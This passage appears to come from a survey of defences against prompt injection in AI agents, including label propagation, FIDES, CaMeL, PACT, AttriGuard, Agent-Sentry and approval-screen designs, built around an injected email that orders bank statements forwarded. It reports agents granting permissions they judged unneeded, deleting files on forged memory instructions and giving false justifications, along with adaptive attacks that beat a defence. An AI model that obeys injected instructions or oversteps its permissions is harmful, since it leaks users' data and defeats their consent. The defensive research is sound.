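Some of the refusals of "needed" permissions may have been reasonable. Three outside experts checked the categories and disagreed about one request classed as needed, in which the contacts application asked for access to the phone while the agent was only looking somebody up. GPT-5 granted that request in just 6.7% of trials, which lowers its overall figure. Most of the experts agreed with the researchers on every request classed as unneeded.

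A further test changed only the application name in the dialog, which acts as a source label. During a calendar task, the agents granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar and none of 32 otherwise identical requests that appeared to come from PiMusic, a music player. The label had a large effect, but it didn't make the agents examine the request. When a dialog gave the nonsensical reason that the calendar needed the user's contacts to share playlists, the four models together granted the request in 43 of 56 trials during calendar tasks and in 6 of 41 during music tasks. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the name fitted the current task, although Gemini often granted the calendar's request during music tasks too. In some of its reasoning, Gemini wrote that it could not see why the permission was needed, then granted it to get on with the task. The paper rightly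 treats such reasoning as an illustration, since it may not reflect what produced the decision.

The exact rates deserve little weight, because the study used a single agent framework and inserted its dialogs artificially, and newer models may do better. Its basic instructions contained no guidance on permissions, which a commercial product might well include. They also gave the agent functions for tapping, typing and going back but none for asking the user a question, so it had no proper way to leave the decision to the user, though it could still have tapped "Deny".

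Android designed its permission dialogs to obtain a person's decision, but when an agent taps "Allow", the application gets the permission even if no person saw the request. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* suggests a separate layer that would approve well-tested, low-risk requests automatically and refer the rest to the user, but it does not test one. Such a layer would have to reject the agent's taps, so the phone would first need to distinguish them from the user's.

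## How can an AI agent's software trace an action to its source?

When an agent clicks "Send", the click doesn't show who wanted the email sent. That evidence has to come from earlier, in the software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions it proposes. The model proposes an action by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The software can log every tool call and the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, but it can't log which part of that text led to which call. Researchers have tried several ways around this limitation.

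### Labels that pass from input to output

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that goes back to the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and works out a label for everything derived from it. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and a web page or an incoming email is untrusted. Label propagation then follows the rule that a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input:

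label(result) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input n))

where untrusted ranks below trusted. A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted email is untrusted, however little of the email survives in it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) begins with a scheme that gives each of a language model's responses the combined label of everything in the context, because any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. In the Acme case, the context is trusted until the agent opens the email. After that, the whole context is untrusted, and so is every tool call the agent makes from it. The payment and the forwarding of the bank statements are therefore both labeled untrusted. A rule that lets only trusted calls move money or send mail would block both, and without the rule both would go ahead.

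More detailed labels don't fix this. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written the data, with the lists merged when two pieces of data are combined. The payment and the forwarding would then both carry the label "user, Acme", which is easier to read than "untrusted" but still wouldn't distinguish them.

Confidentiality labels, which list who may read a piece of data, do separate the two actions. Anything derived from two documents can be read only by those on both lists. The outside address is not on the list for the bank statements, so the software refuses to send them there. This limits the damage, but the check doesn't depend on who asked. It would also stop the user from sending the statements to an accountant who wasn't on the list, and it would not stop the agent from following an emailed instruction to delete something.

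### Keeping the email away from the planner

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES, in which the model that chooses the actions, the planner, normally works without reading untrusted text. When a tool returns text that would lower the label of the context, the software stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A separate "quarantined" model can read what is in the variable, but it has no tools. The Acme payment would go like this:

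1. The planner has only the user's request, and it calls the tool that fetches this morning's email from Acme. The software stores the body of the email in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the amount and the account number. That model reads the whole email, including the order to forward the statements, but all it can do is return an answer. The software stores the answer in another variable, with an untrusted label.
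3. The planner proposes `send_money` with the extracted details. The software fills in the values, checks the call against its policy and runs it.

The planner never receives the order to forward the statements, so nothing prompts it to propose doing so. The payment also has more than one label, which accurately reflects where its parts came from. The choice to pay is trusted because the planner made it from the user's request, while the amount and the account number are untrusted.

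Some requests, such as "pay Acme unless they say it's already settled", make the planner's next step depend on the email's contents. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which the planner may then read. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't fit a new instruction into it.

An altered account number remains a problem. A policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could never pay this invoice, because the user didn't type the number. The policies that Costa and colleagues tested did not check arguments in this way, so a payment to a thief's account number in the email would probably have gone through.

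The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts and plants instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. The benchmark counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers rejected those results after inspecting them by hand. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

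| Simulated account | No defence | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of what the single label loses, except in travel, where the policy already let most tools run on untrusted data. But it still fails nearly half of the banking tasks. Some failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names, and a stronger model, o1, did better. In other failures, FIDES worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment once the planner has read the file. These are delegated instructions, and a label with only two values cannot record that the user approved them.

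The security result also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company setting up its own mail agent would have to guess which fields an attacker could write to.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published earlier in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also separates the planner from a quarantined model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as implementations of Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023. CaMeL's planner works out the steps without any outside data, and a custom interpreter carries them out and checks each call against a policy. For the Acme request, the plan would be to find the email, extract the details and pay. Nothing in the email can add a step, but the agent also can't adapt if the email says Acme now puts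 its invoices on a website.

Two later papers measured how CaMeL affects task completion and speed. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, found that CaMeL stopped every attack on a slightly reduced version of AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0%, and the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 165. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-SENTRY*, also saw no successful attacks, but completed tasks fell from 77.3% to 37.1% and the time rose from 4 seconds to 27. Both teams were proposing competing defences and had less reason than CaMeL's designers to get the best out of it, but they were separate teams and both found a large drop in completed tasks.

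### A label for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that untrusted text does harm when it supplies an argument of a tool call that determines how the agent uses its authority. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A check that can only allow or block the whole call can't enforce this. Blocking every call that the page has influenced would stop the legitimate summary, but allowing them all would also let through a call in which the page has supplied an attacker's address.

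Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role. An argument can be a target (such as a recipient or an account), a command, a credential, content, a selector that picks out an object, or a control that changes how the tool behaves. Each value carries a list of its sources and a trust level, and there are four levels:

trusted constant > user > tool output > external

When the agent combines values, the new value keeps all their sources and takes their lowest trust level. Before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's trust level with the minimum for that argument's role. An argument used as content may come from outside, but one used as a target has to come from the user or a more trusted source.

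A full record for the two Acme actions would look like this:

| Part of the action | Payment | Forwarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of action | user | Acme's email |
| Recipient | Acme's email | Acme's email |
| Amount, or attachment | Acme's email | the user's bank records |

PACT doesn't track the top row, which shows who asked. It tracks the other two, where the payment depends on the email more than the forwarding does. By default, PACT would probably block both actions, because its rules classify an account as a target and the number came from outside.

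PACT can release the payment if it accepts a certificate from a trusted procedure, which might compare the account number with the one the user paid last time or ask the user to confirm it. The certificate covers only the check that failed and only that kind of argument. The email stays in the list of sources, so the record would still show where the number came from. The forwarding address would fail the same comparison because the user has never sent anything there.

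PACT can't help when the harm lies in the choice of action. An email that told the agent to freeze the user's bank card might supply no arguments, and every value in the call could come from trusted constants. Fan and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover such attacks. FIDES does label the choice of action, and it can also treat a recipient and a message differently, although Fan and colleagues describe it as judging whole calls. In AgentDojo runs by Fan and colleagues, FIDES stopped few or no attacks beyond those that failed without it. Costa's team reported that no attacks succeeded against FIDES, so the two teams may not have tested the same thing.

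PACT made no mistakes on 17 small test scenarios when given perfect information about sources, which shows that the rule is sound. A full run on AgentDojo was harder because the software had to work out roles and sources for itself. On the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% for CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% with no defence. The evidence for security is weak because there were only 27 attacks, and the undefended agents resisted all but one to three of them.

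PACT correctly inferred where a value came from 77.4% of the time in a test on 20 real tools, which is the paper's most important result for source labels. It first looks for an exact match with something the user typed or a tool returned, then for a recognisable transformation of such a value, and uses a language model for some of the rest. When the source of an important argument is uncertain, PACT treats the argument as low-trust. This is sensible for blocking, because a wrong guess usually just stops a harmless action. But showing users the wrong source in more than a fifth of cases would be a serious fault, and the display would need to show "unknown" instead of the cautious guess.

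Tracing an action is difficult partly because data changes as it passes between tools. An agent may summarise a web page with one tool and pass the summary to another. A check that considers only the last step would then record the summariser as the source, not the web page. When Fan and colleagues switched off tracking across steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

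### Running the decision again

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, doesn't follow data through the agent. It tests whether the agent would still make the same call if the outside text had less power to give orders. The ideal measure is what they call the control effect of the outside text on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p* is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀ is the probability after reading a version that keeps the facts but gives no orders. To take invented numbers, if the agent proposes the payment with probability 0.90 on the original email and 0.88 on the neutral version, the control effect is about 0.02. If the forwarding drops from 0.60 to 0.01, it is about 4.1.

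Commercial models don't generally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a second run as a substitute:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it back.
2. Another language model rewrites the outside text. It turns anything that looks like code or structured data into plain description, and changes "you should send the report" into "the text states that the report should be sent". A stronger setting also removes reasons such as "this is required to complete the task".
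3. The software runs the agent again with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten text. Fixing the earlier actions matters, because otherwise the two runs could drift apart for reasons unrelated to the email.
4. It looks for the held call in the new run. The function has to be the same. If the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
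5. If the call survives, it runs. If not, the software blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The rewritten Acme email still contains the amount and the account number, and the user's request still requires a payment, so the agent should propose the payment again. The order to forward the statements has become a remark that the text contains a request to forward them. Nothing in the user's request requires forwarding them, so the agent should no longer propose it. The test gives the right answer for both actions even though both followed the same email, an advantage over a label on the whole context.

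The method wouldn't detect a fraudulent account number, since the rewriting is meant to preserve such details and the same wrong payment would remain. He and colleagues also exclude cases in which the user hands over a decision completely, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because these either involved such delegation or concerned only the text of an answer, with no action.

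In the remaining cases, none of four standard attacks succeeded against any of the four models tested. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, except that Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell by roughly 20% on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, each of which has to pass the second run.

Standard attacks are a weak test because an attacker can study the defence. In 61 sampled cases, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts per case. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Llama. Other defences that had done well against the standard attacks failed in 25% to 82% of the same cases. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had reduced the order to a hint that more information was available there, which an agent may follow without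 any pressure. In the Acme email, a similar hint would say that Acme's accounts team needs a recent statement to match the payment. If the agent treats this as part of paying an invoice, AttriGuard will allow the forwarding.

Running the agent twice takes time. The average task took 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini, and 41 instead of 14 with Llama.

AttriGuard's test is also limited as a basis for source labels because it weakens all the outside text together. It can show that outside text caused a call, but not which text. If the agent had read Acme's email and a colleague's, the software would have to weaken each email separately to find which one caused the call, and each extra run would add to the delay.

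### Comparing the action with earlier runs

Agents built for one job tend to do the same few things repeatedly. Agent-Sentry, the system Sequeira and colleagues built, learns these patterns from recorded runs, some normal and some under attack. For each action, it records which tools the agent had already used to gather information and where each argument came from, such as a file that supplied the recipient of a payment. It allows actions whose patterns appeared only in normal runs and blocks those whose patterns appeared only in attacks. If a pattern appeared in both or is new, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

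The patterns have trouble telling a genuine invoice payment from a fraudulent one because both involve the same steps. In the recorded banking runs, reading a file and then sending money appeared in both normal use and attacks. If a similar agent read Acme's email and proposed a payment, the proposal would therefore go to the judge. The judge gets the user's request, the list of tool calls so far and the proposed call, but not the email, so the email's wording can't affect its decision. The request "Pay this morning's invoice from Acme" clearly supports sending money but not forwarding bank statements, so the judge should refuse the forwarding if the patterns haven't already blocked it.

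A judge that isn't shown the email can't check the account number against the invoice. If the user types "do everything on my to-do list", the judge also can't determine what is on the list or who wrote it.

On a collection of 6,733 recorded and simulated runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 94.6% of the normal runs and missed 9.5% of the attacks, or 13.2% for the banking agent. These figures overstate its performance, because it was tested on the same runs it had learned from. When it had learned from only half of them, it allowed 79.6% of normal runs and missed 7.5% of attacks. Learning from more runs made it more permissive, because patterns that had first appeared only in attacks later appeared in normal runs too, and it then passed them to the judge. After it had learned from all the runs, 62% of the banking runs still had patterns that could not show whether the run was normal or an attack.

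The judge alone missed 19.0% of attacks, so the patterns do help. On AgentDojo, the full system cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 3.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks, but it increased the time from roughly 4 seconds to 8. The paper names two different models for that comparison, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### Asking the model where the instruction came from

He and colleagues argue that users can't protect themselves by asking an agent why it took a surprising action, because a model under an attacker's influence can give a false justification afterwards. The Acme email could even contain one, such as a statement that the user had agreed to the forwarding last week.

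Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied agents with a tool for deleting files. In the main experiments, the agent's memory held a genuine record with an instruction to preserve the files and a forged one, written as an urgent notice from a higher authority, with an instruction to delete them. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, appeared to show that models detect such forgeries and follow them anyway. A keyword search classified 98.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses as detecting the false authority, yet the model deleted the files in 99.3%.

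A corrected version from October withdraws that reading because the keyword search had mostly matched negated phrases. Two judges, who read the responses without knowing which condition each came from, found that at most 1 of 150 called the authority claim fabricated. In a new run that told models to reflect before acting, they expressed doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions. These results give little evidence that a model can identify where its instructions came from and report it if asked. The forgery may not have needed to claim authority, since a casual request that gave only a reason led all ten models tested to delete the files.

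Leong also looked for a record of the source inside four open models. A simple classifier was at least 97.5% accurate at identifying, from a model's internal activations, whether text had come from the system prompt, the user, memory or a retrieved document. But it was nearly as accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and no better than chance when the role markers and delimiters were removed. It probably relied on the formatting, which an attacker may be able to imitate.

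Source labels are safer outside the model's context, where the writers of emails and web pages can't change them. Leong built a monitor, separate from the model, that accepted memory records only if they carried a valid cryptographic signature. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. The check is designed to reject such records, so the test shows that the code works but gives little evidence about whether it would stop determined attackers. A mail agent could do something similar without signatures if the mail program recorded each message's sender in a table that the model can't edit.

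Even a protected label doesn't show that anybody wanted the action. In another of Leong's tests, a program with a valid permission to delete files in one directory induced deletions there in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor confirmed that the permission was genuine and covered the directory, much as Tymshare's operating system had confirmed the compiler's licence. The study is by one independent researcher, who has not released the data or code with the corrected version.

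### Actions that no outside text caused

These methods were all designed to stop prompt injection, and most have trouble with actions that the agent chose itself, such as the monthly payment to Acme. If the planner has read only the user's request, FIDES labels the choice of action trusted, as if the user had made it. In AttriGuard's second run, the agent would probably propose the same monthly payment, because the email didn't cause it. Agent-Sentry's judge might flag the payment because the user asked for only one, but the action reaches the judge only if the learned patterns don't decide the case first.

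To attribute such an action to the agent, the software needs a separate check on whether the request covers it.

The table compares the methods on the Acme case. The costs come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | What a person could read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One label for the whole context | that outside text was present | any difference between the payment and the forwarding | banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% | "untrusted" on every action after the email |
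| Hiding outside text from the planner (FIDES, CaMeL) | new steps ordered by the email | an altered account number, unless the policy checks arguments | FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks; CaMeL completed about 37% of all tasks and took 7 to 14 times as long | with FIDES, a source for the choice of action and for each detail |
| A label for each argument (PACT) | outside text in a recipient, command or credential | harmful actions that take no details from the email | completed 38% to 46% of tasks, against 46% to 60% undefended; someone must also define or check the roles for each tool | a source for each detail, wrong in over a fifth of cases, but not who asked |
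| Running the decision again (AttriGuard) | calls that depend on the email giving orders | an altered account number, and orders that pass for part of the task | about three times as long | "outside content caused this", without naming the source |
| Known patterns and a judge (Agent-Sentry) | patterns seen only in attacks, and actions that don't fit the request | attacks that resemble normal work | recorded runs to learn from, and about twice as long | the tools used and the source of each detail, plus the judge's verdict |
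| Asking the model | nothing reliably | forged authority, and its own mistakes | one more response | a fluent explanation that may be false |

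## What should an approval screen show, and who should write it?

In many products the agent describes its own action when it asks for approval, so anyone who can influence the agent can also influence the description. In the Acme case, the model that describes the outgoing email to the user has already read the order to forward the bank statements.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) measured how much approval decisions depend on who writes the description. They used 15 language models as approvers and showed each one the same requests, both as the agent's own description and as a card that trusted code had built from the actual tool call. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card.

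With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, against none with the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the researchers had put placeholder text where the body of a message would normally be, and the models refused to send the placeholder when the card displayed it. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%. No people took part, so these results don't show how often a person would notice a harmful request.

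### Four conditions for a faithful approval

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) calls the missing property Consent Integrity and defines it by four conditions. Let *A* be an action with real consequences, and *R*(*A*) the representation of it that the user sees.

1. Truthful rendering: trusted software outside the agent computes *R*(*A*) from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
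2. Faithfulness: *R*(*A*) includes the facts about *A* that matter for security, even when the action is in an encoded form that obscures them.
3. Trusted path: *R*(*A*) reaches the user, and the answer comes back, over a channel where the agent can't draw, cover anything up or answer for the user.
4. Binding to execution: no different action *A*′ can run on the approval that the user gave for *R*(*A*).

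In the forwarding case, the first two conditions would put the outside address and the bank statements on the screen. The third would stop the agent from clicking "Allow", and the fourth would stop it from using the approval for one email to send another.

Weng focuses on coding agents, and the second condition lists facts such as network destinations, reads of passwords or keys, and irreversible deletion, but not who asked for the action. A screen could therefore meet all four conditions without showing the user that the order to forward the statements came from an email.

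### What you see is what you sign

Engineers who work on digital signatures have used the phrase "what you see is what you sign" since the 1990s to mean that the document on the screen must match the data the signature covers. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase is never literally true, because a signer sees one possible representation of the bits and not the bits themselves. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, add that it is extremely difficult to tell whether an ordinary computer is working as it should, which makes signing on one untrustworthy in principle. Their method applies directly only to plain text.

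Payment systems have had to meet a narrower version of the requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank that has to apply strong authentication to a remote electronic payment to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. These rules, known as dynamic linking, require truthful display and binding, but only for two facts about one kind of action. They wouldn't apply to forwarding the bank statements, because no money moves.

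W3C's draft web standard *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) requires the browser itself to show the payment details, in a way that a malicious website can't bypass. According to MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation*, the dialog shows the merchant's name, the card or account, and the amount and currency. The browser then passes the same data to the user's authenticator, such as a fingerprint reader, which signs it for the bank to check. The merchant's page still supplies the payee's name and the amount, so the signature proves what the user saw but not that the merchant supplied those details honestly.

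Weng points out two differences between these systems and agents. First, in a hardware wallet, a small device for approving cryptocurrency transfers, the trusted part draws the screen and the suspect software is elsewhere, whereas an agent is itself the suspect software and normally writes the description. Second, a transfer consists of a payee and an amount, which people understand, but a coding agent's action may be a line of shell commands that downloads a program and runs it. Somebody has to translate that line for the user without the agent's help, which is a much harder version of the problem Lioy and colleagues saw in ordinary documents.

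### Actions that the software cannot interpret

No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng weakens the second condition. The software must display every relevant fact that it can reliably extract, and if it can't classify something, it must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a harmful action runs without the software showing the relevant fact or warning that it couldn't inspect the action.

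Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines and tested it on two public collections that other people had written. The first catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and yielded 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of these pass without a prompt. All of them used programs on its list of trusted tools, which need no prompt unless something looks dangerous. The second collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable, nearly always because the tool wasn't on the list.

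A longer list would mean fewer prompts, but more abuse would get through. Weng regards this trade-off as the main finding and doesn't think a program that inspects only commands can avoid it. Better analysis helps a little. Recognising more kinds of dangerous file access reduced the share of abuse commands that got through from 15.0% in an earlier version to 10.0%.

The abuse figure is less reassuring than it looks because most of it comes from commands the prototype couldn't inspect. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of the 1,330 abusive commands and marked another 792 (about 60%) uninspectable. The "uninspectable" warning was more common on normal commands than on abusive ones, so it would tell a user almost nothing about whether to refuse. The 87.0% rate for normal commands probably overstates how often a real user would see the warning, because the collection gives obscure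 tools as much weight as everyday ones. The tests also involved no live agent, and Weng assumed, rather than built, the trusted path and the barrier that forces every action through the checker.

A mail agent's actions are easier to display than shell commands. A call such as `send_email(recipient, attachment)` already names its recipient and file, so trusted code can copy them to the screen without decoding anything.

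### The Verifiable Action Card

Web pages lie somewhere between the two. A browser agent may only click a button, and the effect of the click depends on the form behind it. For *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the form and shows the user what the click will submit.

The first, provenance fencing, puts markers around everything that comes from a web page before the model reads it. Irshad and colleagues don't expect the model to follow the markers reliably, so the rest of the design works even when it doesn't.

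The second is an action descriptor. Just before the agent clicks, trusted code inspects the button and its form and records the type of action, the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. A button can carry any label, but the descriptor takes the real recipient and amount from the form's fields, including hidden ones.

The third component is the card itself. The browser draws it in its own interface, outside the page, so the page can't restyle it or push part of it out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button, and the card shows whether the details came from the user or the page.

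The fourth component, the risk gate, first decides whether the click would commit the user to something, such as sending a form. It bases this on how the form works, not on the button's label. It then compares the descriptor with the user's typed instruction and gives the action an elevated risk if any of three conditions holds:

elevated = (external recipient that the user did not mention) or (amount that the user did not mention) or (instruction that asks for no committing action at all)

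An elevated action gets a warning banner, while other commits need only a single tap. The gate checks whether the recipient or amount appears in the user's words, and if not, it attributes the action to the page. It doesn't trace where a value came from. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that this matching can miss a paraphrase or flag a legitimate recipient the user only implied.

The last component is execution binding. When the browser sends the form, it compares the outgoing recipient and amount with those the user approved and stops if either has changed. One passage of the paper also compares the type of action and the destination site, but none mentions the uploaded file. For the mail agent, an approval would have to cover attachments too. Kodathala and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the whole call that the user approved and running only the stored copy.

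### What the tests of the card measured

The researchers built web pages for 24 test scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They compared the card to having no confirmation and to a dialog based on the button's label. They also tested the card without provenance fencing.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
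| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Dialog based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The dialog based on the label barely helped. The card hardly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, because the agent failed about a fifth of them even without a confirmation step.

The paper describes its models inconsistently. The 293 trials behind the table came from five models, and GPT-4.1 had a separate run of 40. Only gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran on all 24 scenarios, and they account for 248 of the 293 trials. The other three, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, ran once on part of the suite, and Qwen3.6-27B contributed seven trials. Without a confirmation step, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 80% to 100%,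 which is correct only without Gemini's 68%.

A short program stood in for the user. With the card on screen, it refused every action marked as elevated risk and approved everything else. The 0% therefore means that the software caught the attacks in the suite, either by marking them as elevated risk or by detecting a change after approval. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show a person would have read the card and refused, and they call for a study with real users.

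The run without provenance fencing removed only the markers around the page text. It kept the comparison with the user's words, which determined what the simulated user refused, so the run doesn't show that an approval screen can do without source information. It supports only the narrower conclusion that the markers added little once the gate was in place. The markers may have discouraged some attempts, since agents reached the harmful click in 76% of attack trials with them and 79% without them, but the difference is small.

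### The Acme payment fails the test

The user who typed "pay this morning's invoice from Acme" gave no amount and no account number. If the agent fills in a payment form on the bank's website, the gate will find two details that the user never mentioned. This is how the gate's three conditions would apply to the payment, and to the forwarding if the agent used a webmail page:

| Condition | Payment | Forwarding |
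| --- | --- | --- |
| External recipient that the user did not mention | yes, the account number | yes, the outside address |
| Amount that the user did not mention | yes | no amount |
| Instruction that asks for no committing action | no, the user typed "pay" | no, the user typed "pay" |
| Result | elevated risk | elevated risk |

The legitimate payment meets more of the conditions than the forwarding. The simulated user would refuse both actions, and a real user would see the same banner for each.

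The third condition was supposed to catch actions the user never asked for, but it checks only whether the user requested any committing action, even a different one. As written, it counts the word "pay" in favor of sending an email.

Irshad and colleagues report that the card never blocked a legitimate task. The legitimate tasks they tested either had no external recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had typed, so this result doesn't cover a payment whose details come from an invoice. People often give an agent this kind of task because they don't want to copy out the details themselves.

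The gate combines the source of the action and the sources of its details into a single result, which loses the distinction between them. The card could avoid this problem by keeping them separate.

### Stating the consequence

A screen can also show every detail of an action accurately but leave out the earlier step that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

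Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent by quoting the original instruction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to judge the action from memory.
- Bind the review to the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's paraphrase.
- Compose the consequence by stating in one place what the action and the earlier steps will do together.
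- Keep every claim checkable by linking it to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the screen shows the user's restriction first. Below that, the file's history appears beside a card showing the exact transfer. A statement directly above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and explains that the send would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The user can open the events that support the statement. On the screen, Hossain and colleagues deliberately don't call the transfer a violation, and leave the user to compare it with the restriction.

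The statement depends on a monitor that records what each file came from. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *n*)

This is a form of label propagation. If the agent merged the user's bank statements into a new PDF, the record would still connect the PDF to the bank. The monitor returns one of three verdicts (allowed, violation or unknown) and can use them to block actions without asking anyone. It returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety or as a detected attack.

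The Acme user set no restriction like "summary totals only", and few people who want an invoice paid would think to add that their bank statements should stay private. Unless a standing policy covered the statements or the recipient, the monitor would have no rule to check the forwarding against and might return "allowed". The user could still see from the screen that a request to pay an invoice had led to an email containing their bank statements.

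Hossain and colleagues warn that users must also trust the consequence statement. A confidently worded statement based on a faulty record could mislead people just as the agent's own description can, and perhaps more effectively, because it looks official. In their user study, 20 volunteers used this screen, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether users notice deliberately wrong statements.

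### Should the agent's explanation appear at all?

An agent may have a useful reason for an action that the tool call doesn't show, such as a supplier's change of address. Weng would show the agent's explanation as clearly marked, untrusted text. Kodathala and colleagues put it in a box that stays closed until the user opens it.

They also tested removing the agent's explanation, using a simulated approver that believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with the full card and explanation, the same rate as with the agent's description alone. When the card omitted the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. But removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of the 15 language models. People probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from these experiments. Until somebody measures it, leaving the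 explanation box closed seems a reasonable compromise, because the user can still open it when the rest of the card is puzzling.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, much as the European payment rules require. Another simulated approver, which overlooked differences at rates the researchers had assumed, let 20% of attacks through with this card and 6% with the full one. The exact percentages depend on the assumed rates, but the short card omitted an email's subject, body and extra recipients, so no approver could have objected to them.

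### A screen for the Acme forwarding

Suppose the agent has read Acme's email and proposes to send the bank statements to the outside address. The example screen below combines the ideas above. Nobody has tested it with users, and the addresses are invented.

Trusted code in the mail program would draw the screen in an area that the agent can't write to or click on. Showing the screen on the user's phone would be safer if the computer were under attack. Kodathala and colleagues found that a trusted screen on the same computer did as well as a phone, but they never tampered with the computer's display in their experiments.

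1. "You asked: 'pay this morning's invoice from Acme'". These are the user's exact words, copied from the record of what they typed. The agent's summary of the task might have expanded it to "handle the Acme invoice", which could cover almost anything.

2. "The agent wants to: send an email". The software takes the action from the tool call. It comes immediately after the user's request so that the user can see the mismatch between paying and emailing before reading any details.

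3. "To: records@example.net (address taken from an email). You have never written to this address". The screen should list every recipient, including anyone in copy, and give full addresses because a display name can be whatever somebody chose to type. The second sentence comes from the user's own sent mail. A new address isn't proof of fraud, but most people would want to know.

4. "Attached: your bank statements for July, August and September. Open". The description comes from the record of where the files originated, because the agent may have renamed them. The user can open the attachments to check.

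5. "Who asked for this: an email from billing@acme.example, not you. Show the passage". This line answers the question that the rest of the screen can't. It gives the sending address and doesn't claim that Acme wrote the message, since an intruder may have used Acme's account. The passage itself stays behind a link and opens as plain text marked as the sender's words. Otherwise the screen would give the sender of the email space to argue for approval.

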